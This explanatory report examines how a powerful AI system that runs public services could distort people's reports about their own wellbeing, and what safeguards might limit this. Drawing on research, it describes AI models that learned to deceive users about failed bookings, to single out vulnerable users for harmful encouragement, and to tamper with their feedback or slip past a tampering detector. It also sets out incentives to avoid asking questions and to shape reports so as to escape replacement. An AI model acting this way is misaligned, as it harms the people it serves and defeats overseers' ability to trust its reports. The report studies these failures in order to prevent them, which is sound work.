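# Safeguards for Uncoerced Human Testimony About Experience to a Superintelligent System

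## What experiential testimony is and where it can be distorted

Experiential testimony is a person's own report of what an experience, or a stretch of life, is like for them. A patient gives it when she tells a nurse how bad her pain is, as does a man who answers a survey question about how satisfied he is with his life. Governments already gather it in bulk, and close to 90% of the member states of the OECD, an association of mostly rich countries, now collect data on life satisfaction. *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), part of the OECD's guidelines for statistical offices, describes the subject as the ways people experience and think about their lives.

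A superintelligent AI system, meaning one that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, could depend on people's reports about their experience and also have the means to shape them. No such system exists, so the evidence comes from formal models, experiments with present-day AI, and human institutions that take testimony from people in their power, such as police forces and parole boards.

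Suppose a system runs the public services of a region of ten million people: the hospitals, housing office, benefits, schools, care homes and prison. It is told to improve how these people's lives feel to them, and it finds out how well it is doing largely by asking them. A person who answers is a witness. Elicitation is everything done to get the answer (choosing the person, asking the question, prompting, and writing down the reply). The channel is the chain of people, forms and devices that carries the reply from the witness to the system.

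### Why the system would have to ask

The system may have no experiences of its own to judge by, and any it had might be very unlike a widow's grief or a prisoner's boredom. It could observe people's sleep, spending, tone of voice, blood pressure and perhaps brain scans, but these indicate feelings only after somebody has matched them to what people say. For example, a pattern of brain activity indicates pain because people who showed that pattern said that they hurt. Reports have their own faults, which this report discusses later along with the reliability of introspection, but the other measures depend on them.

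Language models can already predict, crudely, how people rate their lives, so one could argue that a good enough predictor needs no reports. On this view, a system that could work out from a tenant's file that she would rate her life at 4 out of 10 would not need to ask her. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) gave four models short profiles of 1,000 respondents from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and had them predict each person's life satisfaction. The predictions were more accurate in some places than in others. In September 2026, *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) gave a similar task to six newer models. Their predictions largely kept the social and economic pattern in the real answers but were much less spread out.

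Some bunching is to be expected. Write Y for a person's answer and X for their profile. The spread of answers then splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

The first part is the difference between profiles, and the second is the difference among people who share a profile. A predictor that returns the average answer for each profile reproduces the first part and loses all of the second. It misses everyone whose life feels different from what you would expect from their profile, such as the comfortable, healthy man who is miserable, and the system badly needs to hear from these people.

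A high accuracy score can hide the same failure. *Predicting life satisfaction using machine learning and explainable AI* (2025) reports an accuracy of 93.8% but a macro F1-score of only 73%. The F1-score for a class combines the share of its cases that a model finds with the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct. The macro version averages the scores across classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. If the task was to sort people into two classes, the F1-score would be about 97% for the common class and about 49% for the rare one.

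A superintelligent predictor might make such errors very small, but it would still depend a good deal on testimony. The profiles in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* included each person's own rating of their freedom, and the well-being score to be predicted was also self-reported. If frightened tenants say 8 when they mean 4, a perfect predictor of their answers will give 8. The system in the running case is also meant to change people's lives. A link between income and contentment that held before it took over may not hold afterwards, so somebody has to check by asking people.

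The objection does establish that the system could ask far fewer people. It might make predictions for all ten million residents and test them against reports from only 5,000. Each witness would then stand for 2,000 residents, and anyone able to distort a report would gain correspondingly more by doing so.

### Influence, persuasion, manipulation, coercion

Almost everything the system does will change what people report. If it repairs a damp flat, the tenant will be happier and will say so, as intended. Ordinary influence like this changes a person's life or surroundings without any attempt to steer what they report.

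Persuasion here means giving a person reasons openly and leaving the judgment to them. By the test in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence stands up to the person's own scrutiny. Manipulation changes what a person believes, wants or reports by bypassing or deceiving their judgment. It need not involve a falsehood. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tries to keep you off a plane by telling you about real, recent crashes.

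Coercion obtains a report by threatening the witness, retaliating against them, or withholding something they need. It leaves their judgment intact, and they give the report because they see clearly that it is their only acceptable option.

Threats can be hard to tell from offers. For example, the housing office might tell a tenant that her repair will come sooner if she sits for an interview. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* explains two baselines for judging such a proposal, which the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished in 1969. The proposal is an offer compared with what normally happens (repairs take a year), but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because she has a right to a prompt repair and the office would be withholding it. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which other philosophers have disputed. Under the definition above, the proposal is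 a threat, because the tenant needs a dry flat and the office is holding it back.

People can feel pressured to testify even if no one threatens them. Kiener notes that some scholars argue prisoners may feel unable to refuse anything a guard asks, simply because guards control their whole environment. A tenant in the region who has the same system as her landlord, clinic and benefits office is in a milder version of that position, and she may feel unable to refuse even a polite request for a few minutes of her time.

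The boundary of manipulation is also unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) points out that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure commonly count as manipulation even though their targets can see them. This conflicts with one influential view, which defines manipulation as hidden influence. An interviewer who asks a tired man the same question four times hides nothing and threatens nothing. It seems safest to class this as manipulation too, because it wears down his judgment without giving him a new reason to change his answer.

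### Four questions about any influence

Carroll and colleagues sort the notions of manipulation by AI along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to do something if doing it raises the reward the system receives in training. If that reward is the average satisfaction that residents report, the system has an incentive to do anything that raises the reports, whether or not residents' lives improve. It may never act on such an incentive, because it lacks the data, training or ability.

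The intent axis is meant to identify systems that reliably act on an incentive to manipulate. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system when its behaviour can be understood as part of reasoning or planning towards an objective, and they make no claim about minds. One promising test is to block one method of raising scores and see whether the system finds another. If an auditor bans flattering interviewers and the system promptly achieves the same rise in scores another way, the behaviour is unlikely to be accidental.

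Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. On this account, people who know about the influence have been persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. This definition of coercion seems too broad, since it would include an interviewer who merely nags. Covertness is also hard to measure, because asking people whether the system influenced them can prompt them to say yes.

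Judging harm means comparing how a person has fared with how they would otherwise have fared. Their starting state is a poor baseline because people change without any manipulation, often for the better. Estimating how they would have changed without the system is better, but in a region where the system runs the clinics and schools, deciding what "without the system" means is partly a political choice.

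A designer can act before settling all four, because lowering the incentive to influence people and making the influence easier to see reduce the risk under nearly any definition. Intent and harm are harder to use as targets, since there is no agreed measure of intent and judgments of harm depend on contested values.

### Extracted testimony

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey explains what goes wrong when institutions get people to say something and then believe it. Her *False Confessions and Testimonial Injustice* (2020) and her book *Criminal Testimonial Injustice* (2023) examine confessions to crimes that the speaker did not commit. Vinten's review of the book, *Jennifer Lackey, Criminal Testimonial Injustice* (2024), cites her count that 29% of the 375 people in the United States cleared by DNA evidence since 1989 had cases that involved a false confession.

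Marty Tankleff was seventeen when police accused him of attacking his parents. He denied it for hours. His interrogators then lied to him, saying that his hair was in his dead mother's hand and that his father had woken from a coma and named him as the attacker. Tankleff confessed, recanted at once, and went to prison on the confession alone. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2008.

Lackey's central idea is epistemic agency, roughly a person's capacity to believe and speak in response to reasons and evidence. Interrogators extract testimony when they get it by coercion, manipulation or deception that subverts this capacity. Lackey holds that the extraction is one wrong and that the court commits another when it gives the extracted testimony more belief than it deserves and sets aside everything the person says once free to speak. For example, a man's single confession under pressure may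 outweigh twenty years of denials. She calls the combination of the two wrongs agential testimonial injustice.

The account does not depend on whether the words are true. A tenant who exaggerates her misery to get a better flat is lying, but her agency is intact and nobody has extracted anything from her. An extracted report may be accurate, but it cannot stand as the person's word.

Lackey also borrows psychologists' distinction between compliant and internalized false confessions, which is important for choosing safeguards. In a compliant confession, the suspect knows that what he says is false and says it to stop the pressure. In an internalized one, he comes to believe it. Lackey cites an experiment by Robert Nash and Kimberly Wade, who showed participants doctored video of themselves taking money in a computer gambling task. All of them signed a confession, 63% fully believed it and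 another 20% partly did. Privacy and a chance to retract may help a compliant witness, but they do little for someone who has internalized the story, because he believes it and will repeat it in private.

Critics have questioned how new the theory is. Vinten argues that Miranda Fricker's older account of testimonial injustice, which centres on people whom prejudiced hearers believe too little, has a broad enough notion of prejudice to cover Lackey's cases. That dispute does not affect the practical lesson. A larger worry is how far the analogy holds. A confession concerns a public event that DNA can sometimes check, but no laboratory test can check a report that life in the care home feels lonely. This makes the problem worse for the system in the running case, because it has to rely much more heavily on how the report came about.

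In the book *Criminal Testimonial Injustice*, the closest parallel to experiential testimony is the parole hearing, where prisoners speak about their remorse. Glomski and Friedman's (2024) review, which has the same title as the book, describes how defendants and prisoners may be instructed in what to say and how to say it, and how those who fail to show the right remorse fare worse. A board that hears remorse under these conditions learns very little about what the prisoner feels.

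### Six points of interference

A report can go wrong at six places between a person's life and the system's records. Criminal justice supplies an example of each.

1. Who is selected. The system could interview the residents it expects to be content, or pliable. Police pursued Eric Weakley, a teenager with a reputation as a follower whom others could easily intimidate, until he confessed to a murder, as Glomski and Friedman recount.
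2. Who actually speaks. A care-home resident's name may stand on a report that a relative, a carer or a program composed. Weakley later said that police and prosecutors had given him all the details of the crime scene to which he testified.
3. How they are asked. This takes in wording, order, tone and the interviewer. Police have shown eyewitnesses a photograph of only one suspect, or told them whom other witnesses had picked.
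4. Who can be identified and made to pay. Lackey imagines a woman who says that her partner has never been abusive while he sits next to her, and who takes it back once she is out of his control. A tenant who thinks that the housing office will read her answers has a similar reason to be careful.
5. What is recorded. An hour of talk becomes a number or a three-line summary, and a retraction may never reach the file. Jurors sometimes see film of a confession without the hours of questioning that came before it.
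6. What the person had come to feel and believe beforehand. Michael Crowe, whose sister had been stabbed to death, concluded after several sessions of false evidence that he must have killed her, though he could not say how. Over ten years a system that runs the schools and the care homes could teach people to expect little, and they would then report, quite sincerely, that they are satisfied.

Unlike the others, the sixth point can make a report misleading even when every later step is flawless. If people are selected fairly, asked neutral questions and allowed to answer in secret, their testimony will still reflect any lasting effects of the earlier influence.

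### Three dispositions

Suppose reported satisfaction in the care homes rises because the system now holds its interviews just after family visits. Quite different systems could have made this change.

An optimizing system aims to help the residents do well. It tried several timetables and kept the one with the best scores. It has no plan to mislead anyone and will explain what it did if an auditor asks. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Marcia Baron's view that a manipulator need not be aware of any intent to manipulate, and that having an aim and being reckless about the means is enough. This system could fit that description.

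A system indifferent to honesty isn't hostile to the residents either, but it also uses its own explanations to raise its score, so it tells the auditor the truth only when that helps. A hostile system has aims that conflict with the residents' interests and wants the testimony to hide that conflict. It might even accept lower scores for a while to avoid attention.

If the system must log its reason for every change to the timetable, a well-meaning system will expose the problem in its log, while one that is indifferent to honesty will fill the log with plausible excuses. Cutting the tie between reports and the system's score works in both cases because it removes what either system stood to gain. It does much less against a hostile system, which has its own reasons for wanting a ward to stay quiet.

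These are idealized types, and a real system may not keep to one. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested present-day language models in several settings and found no stable propensity to manipulate across contexts. Rewards and the user's permissiveness mattered most when the manipulation involved misrepresenting future actions or taking manipulative ones, while the difficulty of the manipulation mattered most when it involved distorting the facts. An auditor who has found the system candid about waiting times in the hospitals would therefore have to test it again before trusting how it takes testimony in the prison.

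## Limiting what the system gains by shaping reports

A system scored on residents' reports can raise its score by shifting their reports or preferences in its favour. The gain from doing so is its influence incentive. Researchers have proposed several ways to remove or weaken this incentive, but each has gaps.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a small model of the problem. At each step, an AI system either shows a man named Bob conspiracy theories or does nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, and he scores the first showing at -100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores every further showing at +100. Doing nothing scores 0 and lets him drift back to his earlier views.

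Over H steps, a system that always shows him conspiracy theories collects:

-100 + 100(H - 1) = 100(H - 2)

Bob's scores total -100 over one step, zero over two, and a positive number over anything longer. So if the system looks more than two steps ahead and adds up his scores as he gives them, its best policy is to convert him and keep him converted, after which the scores he gives are sincere.

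Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for people who can change from one state of mind to another but not back. If the best average score after the change is higher than the best average score without it by any fixed margin, then causing the change becomes optimal once the system plans far enough ahead, because the loss from changing someone happens once while the gain keeps accumulating.

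Suppose a campaign in the region's care homes teaches residents to expect less. It irritates them at first, and average reported satisfaction falls by 0.3 points for a year. In every later year, satisfaction is 0.1 points above its original level, so the campaign breaks even after four years. A system that expects to run the care homes for decades would gain a lot from it.

Making the system short-sighted would remove this incentive, but it can create others. A website that optimizes only for the next click can be expected to serve clickbait, because it does not account for the user's later disappointment. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

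Their definition of influence is deliberately broad. A system influences a person if the person's preferences, beliefs or emotions develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing. A good therapist influences people in this sense, so finding an influence incentive doesn't establish that the influence would be bad. We can't tell from the numbers in Bob's example either. They would be the same if we replaced the conspiracy theories with physiotherapy, which a patient hates at first and later values, and most people would welcome that influence.

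### Which version of the person should judge?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of trying to fix the problem by choosing more carefully whose scores count. They find that each either rewards undesirable influence or is too cautious to be of much use.

| Objective | Who judges what the system does | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each moment | The system converts Bob |
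| Final reward | The person as they end up | The system converts Bob even if it plans only one step ahead |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | The system can lock in early preferences, or make the person miserable in their service |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | The system can't help people improve on that path, and may still influence them badly |
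| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system must leave the course of their preferences unchanged | Often the only acceptable policy is to do nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | The system serves clickbait and is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of values that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change people |
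| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that the system could bring about | Often the only acceptable policy is to do nothing |

A survey that asks residents each December how their year has gone is close to the final-reward objective, because it consults only people the system has had all year to influence.

Carroll and colleagues use an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit to explain why going by people's initial preferences may not be the safer option it seems. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves this initial ambition pushes him to become a poet. He comes to dislike poetry, but the system keeps him there because his initial self wanted it, even though he now scores each further step at -10.

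Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, requires a policy to be at least as good as inaction in the judgment of every version of the person that the system could produce. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that no other can improve on for one version without being worse for another. A damp flat is probably an easy case, because no version of the tenant prefers the damp. But Bob's old self objects to the conspiracy theories, so the system has to leave him alone. For a system in charge of schools, the rule could forbid nearly everything, because almost any curriculum will produce some adults who wish they had been taught a different one.

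These toy examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. They also make the designer's task easier by assuming that the system already knows everyone's preferences and how they change, and the objectives can fail even then.

### The human record

Human institutions face the same incentive. The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer have argued that once happiness figures become a policy target, governments gain from manipulating them and people gain from misreporting how they feel. On a smaller scale, staff at Kingston University in London coached students in 2008 to inflate their answers to a student satisfaction survey.

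Unlike Bob, the Kingston students were coached only on their answers, so nobody had to make them happier with their course. They also had their own reason to go along with it, since a poor ranking could make their degrees worth less. If a care home's budget depended on its residents' reported satisfaction, the residents would have a similar reason to inflate their reports, and might well do so without the system doing anything. So removing the system's stake in the reports isn't enough, because the stakes of the witnesses and of every manager in between also matter.

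### Learning a goal that the learner can steer

Bob's system has a known goal, which is to maximize his scores. The regional system would also be learning what residents value while it acts on what it has learned so far. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study such systems in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. A reward function is a rule that scores whatever happens. They define a learning process as one that assigns a probability to each candidate reward function, given everything the learner has done and observed.

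Their main example is a child who is choosing between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent which career to aim for and adopts the answer. Success is easier in banking, where the child can expect a reward of 10, against 1 in medicine. Whether the child can steer the outcome depends on what the parents would say:

- The child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The process is riggable, because the child in effect picks the career by picking the parent. More generally, a process is riggable if the learner's behaviour can change, on average, which reward function it ends up with.
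- Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other. The process is unriggable, since the chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. But whenever the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent still determines the answer.
- The parents always agree, and the child doesn't know on what. Now the process is uninfluenceable. The right career is already a fact about the world, and asking merely reveals it.

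Write h for the learner's history, μ for a way the world might be, and R for a reward function. An uninfluenceable process is one that can be written as:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summed over every μ

The learner's actions affect what it knows about the world (the second factor), but they can't change which goal is tied to each possible world (the first factor).

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but a system can still gain by influencing an unriggable process. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program whose colour depends on a coin toss and whose goal is for its own colour to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that its goal will be for the other side to win. The swap leaves the odds of each goal at one half, so the process is unriggable. The program should still always make the swap, because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

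### The agent that avoids asking

Armstrong and colleagues then built the career example as a gridworld, a tiny simulated world of squares. A robot starts next to a pile of money, which gives a reward of 10 if banking is the right career, and a stethoscope, which gives a reward of 1 if medicine is. It asks a parent by walking to the parent's square, and each move subtracts 0.1 from its reward. Until it has asked, it treats the two careers as equally likely to be right. The researchers compared a standard agent with a counterfactual agent, which treats what the mother would say as the right answer whether or not it asks her.

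| What the parents would say | Standard agent, by its own reckoning | Standard agent, true value | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | -0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, either equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent never asks, because asking would commit it to medicine and a reward of at most 1. If it stays undecided, it can take the money and count half of its value, for a total of 0.5 × 10 - 0.1 = 4.9. But the right career is medicine, so the money is worth nothing and the true value is -0.1, the penalty for the move.

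The other rows show milder faults. When the parents are certain to disagree, the agent gives up 0.4 in both careers by walking to the mother for an answer it could have predicted. When their answers are independent, the agent asks the father because he is closer, and so pursues the wrong career whenever the mother would have disagreed.

The prison in the running case could go wrong in the same way as the first row. Suppose the system gives equal weight to two accounts of what prisoners most want. One is more evening classes, which are cheap, and the other is more time out of their cells, which is expensive. The system correctly predicts that prisoners would say time out of their cells if asked. If it never asks, it can keep providing classes and getting half the credit. An auditor who checked every report on file would find nothing wrong, so audits need to cover the questions the system could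 have asked but didn't.

### Learning from what people would have said

The counterfactual agent uses a remedy that, in theory, works for any learning process. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with an envelope. If you tell a system to maximize whatever goal somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it can't influence the goal. If you tell it to maximize whatever goal will be in the envelope an hour from now, it can write the goal itself. You can instead tell it to maximize the goal that would have been in the envelope in an hour if you had never switched it on. It can still write its own message, but it gains nothing by doing so, because the message isn't evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

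The general method goes as follows:

1. Choose a default policy for the system, such as staying switched off.
2. For each way the world might be, work out what would have happened under that default, including what people would have said.
3. Treat the goal implied by those hypothetical reports as the right goal for that world.
4. Let the system act, and have it use what it observes only as evidence about which world it is in.

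This assumes that the system follows the instruction, that the designer can define its terms, and that a sensible default exists. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that even "asking" and "parent" would need definitions. As for the default, "what tenants would have said if the council still ran the housing office" means something fairly definite in the first year. Thirty years later, when the system has educated half the tenants, it is hard to say who those hypothetical tenants are. And since nobody can observe reports that people never gave, a dishonest system could describe them any way at all. A later section discusses a practical substitute, which is to compare against a group of people who have had no contact with the system.

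The method would also hold people to the preferences they would have had without the system's influence, which may not be good ones. Carroll and colleagues find this flaw in their natural-shifts objective. For example, if a woman would have gone on believing that she deserved her husband's contempt, her preferences would be a poor guide to what the system should do for her.

A further limit is specific to experiential testimony. The regional system uses reports to learn both what people care about and how their lives are going. Counterfactual learning can protect only the first use, because residents in a world without the system never lived in the repaired flats and so can't say what living there is like. The system needs that information from the people whose lives it has changed, and theirs are the reports it is best placed to shape.

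Armstrong and colleagues also warn that if humans can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, because the system can gain by getting them to modify it. Making the process uninfluenceable therefore means settling a great deal in advance and living with any mistakes. That is uncomfortable when no one has ever specified what makes a human life go well, and it is in tension with people's rights to revise a report, which a later section covers. It seems wiser to accept some riggability, keep the power to correct the process, and try to reduce what the system gains from each correction. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable and easier to modify, but they don't supply one.

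### Asking about one action while taking another

Decoupled approval addresses a narrower problem, in which an action corrupts the feedback on that same action. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) calls this tampering and gives the example of a personal assistant that gets its user hooked on games. This makes the user's preferences easier to predict and satisfy, which raises the assistant's ratings. The paper distinguishes the true feedback, which the user would give if nothing had interfered, from the observed feedback that reaches the system.

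It would help to have people judge each action before the system takes it, when the action can't yet have affected their judgment. That is slow, since the system has to wait for every answer. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, get a similar effect without the wait:

1. In a given situation, the system draws an action from its current policy and carries it out.
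2. It separately draws a second action from the same policy, called the query. The two may happen to coincide, but neither draw affects the other.
3. A person says how much they approve of the query.
4. The system adjusts how often it will choose the query action in future. It learns nothing from this answer about the action that it carried out.

Suppose the care-home system chooses between mending the heating, which residents truly rate at 40 out of 100, and serving wine just before the survey, which they truly rate at 10. The wine also adds 40 to any answer they give that day. With ordinary feedback, the heating scores 40 and the wine scores 10 + 40 = 50, so the system learns to serve wine.

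Suppose that, under decoupled approval, the system currently does each half the time. Questions about the heating get 40 on dry days and 80 on wine days, averaging 60. Questions about the wine get 10 and 50, averaging 30. The heating leads by 30 points, which is its true lead. The wine raises every answer equally, so it doesn't improve its own rating relative to the heating's. Uesato and colleagues prove that this cancellation holds on average whenever the corruption adds the same amount to every query, however large the amount.

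They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The agent's feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. A standard agent tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes and collected almost no apples. An agent that learned from approval of its immediate actions, without decoupling, tampered in 26%, and adding decoupling cut this to 12%. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling reduced the rate from 18% to 6%. The rate was also 6% for an agent whose feedback was out of its reach, so the remaining cases were probably accidental bumps. In this experiment, learning from approval of one action at a time accounted for most of the reduction in tampering, and decoupling removed much of what was left.

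Uesato and colleagues tried a more obvious safeguard. They trained a detector to recognize tampering and penalized the agent whenever the detector fired. The agent learned to move each block a little at a time, which the detector missed, and ended up tampering in 84% of episodes.

No people took part in these experiments. The approval came from a program that had been given the value of each action, whereas a real resident would have to judge the long-run effects of actions the system hasn't taken. A resident who says she would approve of a new visiting timetable is making a prediction rather than describing her experience. Decoupled approval is therefore better suited to choosing what the system does than to finding out how people's lives feel.

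Uesato and colleagues say that the assumption that corruption raises every answer equally is also too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise approval of themselves in particular. Suppose the care home drops the wine and runs a publicity campaign, which residents truly rate at 10. While the campaign is running, it adds 40 to their rating of the campaign and nothing to their other ratings. If the system runs it on a fraction p of days, the campaign's average score is 10 + 40p, which beats the heating's 40 once p exceeds three quarters. Decoupling therefore pushes the system away from the campaign while it is rare but entrenches it once it is routine. This fits the suggestion by Uesato and colleagues that their guarantee might survive if such actions are unlikely enough at each step. Persuasion and schooling are mostly of this selective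 kind, because they change what people approve of and not just how generously they rate.

### Language models trained on users' ratings

Researchers have tested whether the incentive produces the behaviour in language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use and theft when users wanted encouragement. When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had gone through.

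In the best-known result, only 2% of the simulated users in a therapy setting would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their background details and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Because the harm was limited to so few users, the model scored no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxicity than it had before training.

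Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the damage. Adding safety data, up to 75% of the training set, helped little but improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which could falsely reassure a developer. Having another model screen out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying about completed bookings, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to spot. A designer who blocks one way of getting good reports should expect the system to learn another.

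All the users in that work were simulated. Later evidence from deployed systems is less dramatic but points the same way. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained to predict when real users would give a "Love" reaction. Across ten past updates to a chatbot, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the reactions that followed. The paper warns that the model would mostly reward a positive tone if used alone. *Position* (2026), which argues for designing language models around users' well-being, notes that OpenAI had to roll back updates that made its models overly flattering. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), OpenAI's 2025 account attributed such a regression to giving short-term preference signals too much weight.

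In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, the closest follow-up to Williams and colleagues, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the model can't tell which users want flattery. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the emotional reactions of simulated users, varying from none to half the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then gave the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In half the posts, the forum had judged the poster to be at fault.

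For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training, the model cleared at-fault posters 3 to 4 points more often. With no such users in training, the rate stayed at about 34%. After training with validation-seekers, the model could still tell who was at fault, but it had lowered its bar for telling anyone they were in the right. Asking for honesty gave no measurable protection. The endorsement rate rose by 11 points for at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points for those who didn't ask.

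When Zhang and colleagues let the model see each user's goal during training, it again targeted users, as in the 2024 work. It endorsed those who sought validation almost every time and became harder on everyone else. This study also used simulated users and one main model. Other language models judged most of the replies, though two human annotators largely agreed with them on a sample of 150.

Together, the two studies suggest that hiding witnesses' identities from the system would change who is harmed without removing its incentive to shape their reports. A system with every resident's medical and housing file can do what the 2024 model did and target only the few who are easy to sway. If it can't tell residents apart, it can't target them, but it still gains from pleasing those who reward flattery, so it may flatter everyone.

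The most direct alternative is to exclude the reports from the system's training and score, and let people use them to decide whether to keep, correct or replace the system. Uesato and colleagues make a similar suggestion about their tampering detector, which developers could use to decide whether to deploy an agent without ever training the agent against it. But replacement decisions can gradually restore the incentive to shape reports. If ministers replace every system whose residents sound unhappy, then over several rounds they will tend to select systems whose residents sound happy, for whatever reason. A system that can foresee this will again have an incentive to shape the reports, this time to avoid being replaced.

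## Drawing witnesses at random

A system that gains from favourable reports can get them without changing anybody's mind, by choosing whom it hears from. It could, for example, make the survey easier to find for anyone who has just had a repair. Drawing witnesses at random prevents this, because a lottery that gives every resident the same chance of testifying selects them regardless of what they would say.

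Even a million volunteers would not do as well as witnesses drawn at random, because collecting more reports does not average out whatever made particular people come forward.

### Why a million volunteers can be worth 400 people

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, splits the error of a survey average into three factors:

sample average - population average = ρ × √((1 - f)/f) × σ

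Here f is the share of the population whose answers the survey records, σ is the standard deviation of answers across the whole population, and ρ is the correlation between whether the survey records a person's answer and what that answer is. If contented people are more likely to respond, ρ is positive and the average comes out too high. The identity follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any sample, provided the recorded answers are true.

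Suppose one million out of 100 million people volunteer, and ρ is 0.005. Then f is 0.01, the middle factor is √99, or about 9.95, and the error is about 0.05σ. A simple random sample of n people has a typical error of σ/√n, which equals 0.05σ when n is about 400. The million volunteers therefore give an estimate about as accurate as one from 400 people chosen at random.

A small difference in response rates can produce that correlation. If half the population is satisfied, ρ reaches 0.005 when 1.05% of satisfied people and 0.95% of dissatisfied people respond. The estimated satisfaction rate is then 52.5% instead of 50%. The usual margin of error for a million reports is 0.1 percentage points, so an analyst would be very confident in the wrong number. A system could cause this difference in response rates by choosing when to send reminders.

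More volunteers help less than you would expect. The equivalent number of random witnesses is roughly:

f/(1 - f) × 1/ρ²

If ρ is 0.05, reports from five million of the region's ten million residents are no more informative than reports from 400 residents drawn at random. A random draw keeps ρ tiny by design, as *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) emphasizes. In this region, its typical size would be about 0.0003, and it would be as likely to be negative as positive.

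Using survey data from the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated that the correlation between reporting a voting preference and supporting Donald Trump was about -0.005. With that correlation, reports from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as those from 400 randomly chosen voters.

He could estimate ρ because officials had since counted the votes. Nobody can estimate it from the sample alone, because the sample includes only people who responded. There will never be an official count of loneliness, so the designer has to control ρ through the way witnesses enter the sample.

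### Two very large vaccine surveys

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys of COVID-19 vaccination with official figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A survey run through Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week, but in April 2021 it was only about as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people. By May it overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses per wave, was 14 points too high. An Axios-Ipsos poll of about 1,000 people was off by 4.2 points, and its margins of error contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

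Both big surveys invited people at random. But the Facebook survey could reach only active Facebook users, and about 1% of those invited took part. The Census Bureau could invite only the 81% or so of households it had a phone number or email address for, and 6 to 8% of invitees took part. About 50% of invitees took part in the Axios-Ipsos poll, which also gave tablets and internet access to people without them. So a random invitation is not enough if most people ignore it or never get it.

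Small surveys can be inaccurate too. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them missed the official figure. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found that 29 of 34 surveys in Germany differed significantly from the benchmark vaccination rate, and 24 of those overestimated it.

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who designed the Facebook survey, objected in *Big data, big problems*. They argue that they built the survey to detect changes and local differences, which it can do despite a steady bias. By their calculation, even in one of the survey's weakest weeks, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as the survey did. They also point out that Meng's correlation no longer has its plain meaning when people misreport.

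Their defence is reasonable for a survey that no one is trying to steer. It depends on the bias staying roughly constant, but Bradley and colleagues found that both big surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. A system trying to show improvement could shift the bias over time by making it slightly easier each month for satisfied residents to respond. An auditor of the regional system therefore shouldn't trust trends among volunteers any more than levels.

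### Who keeps the list

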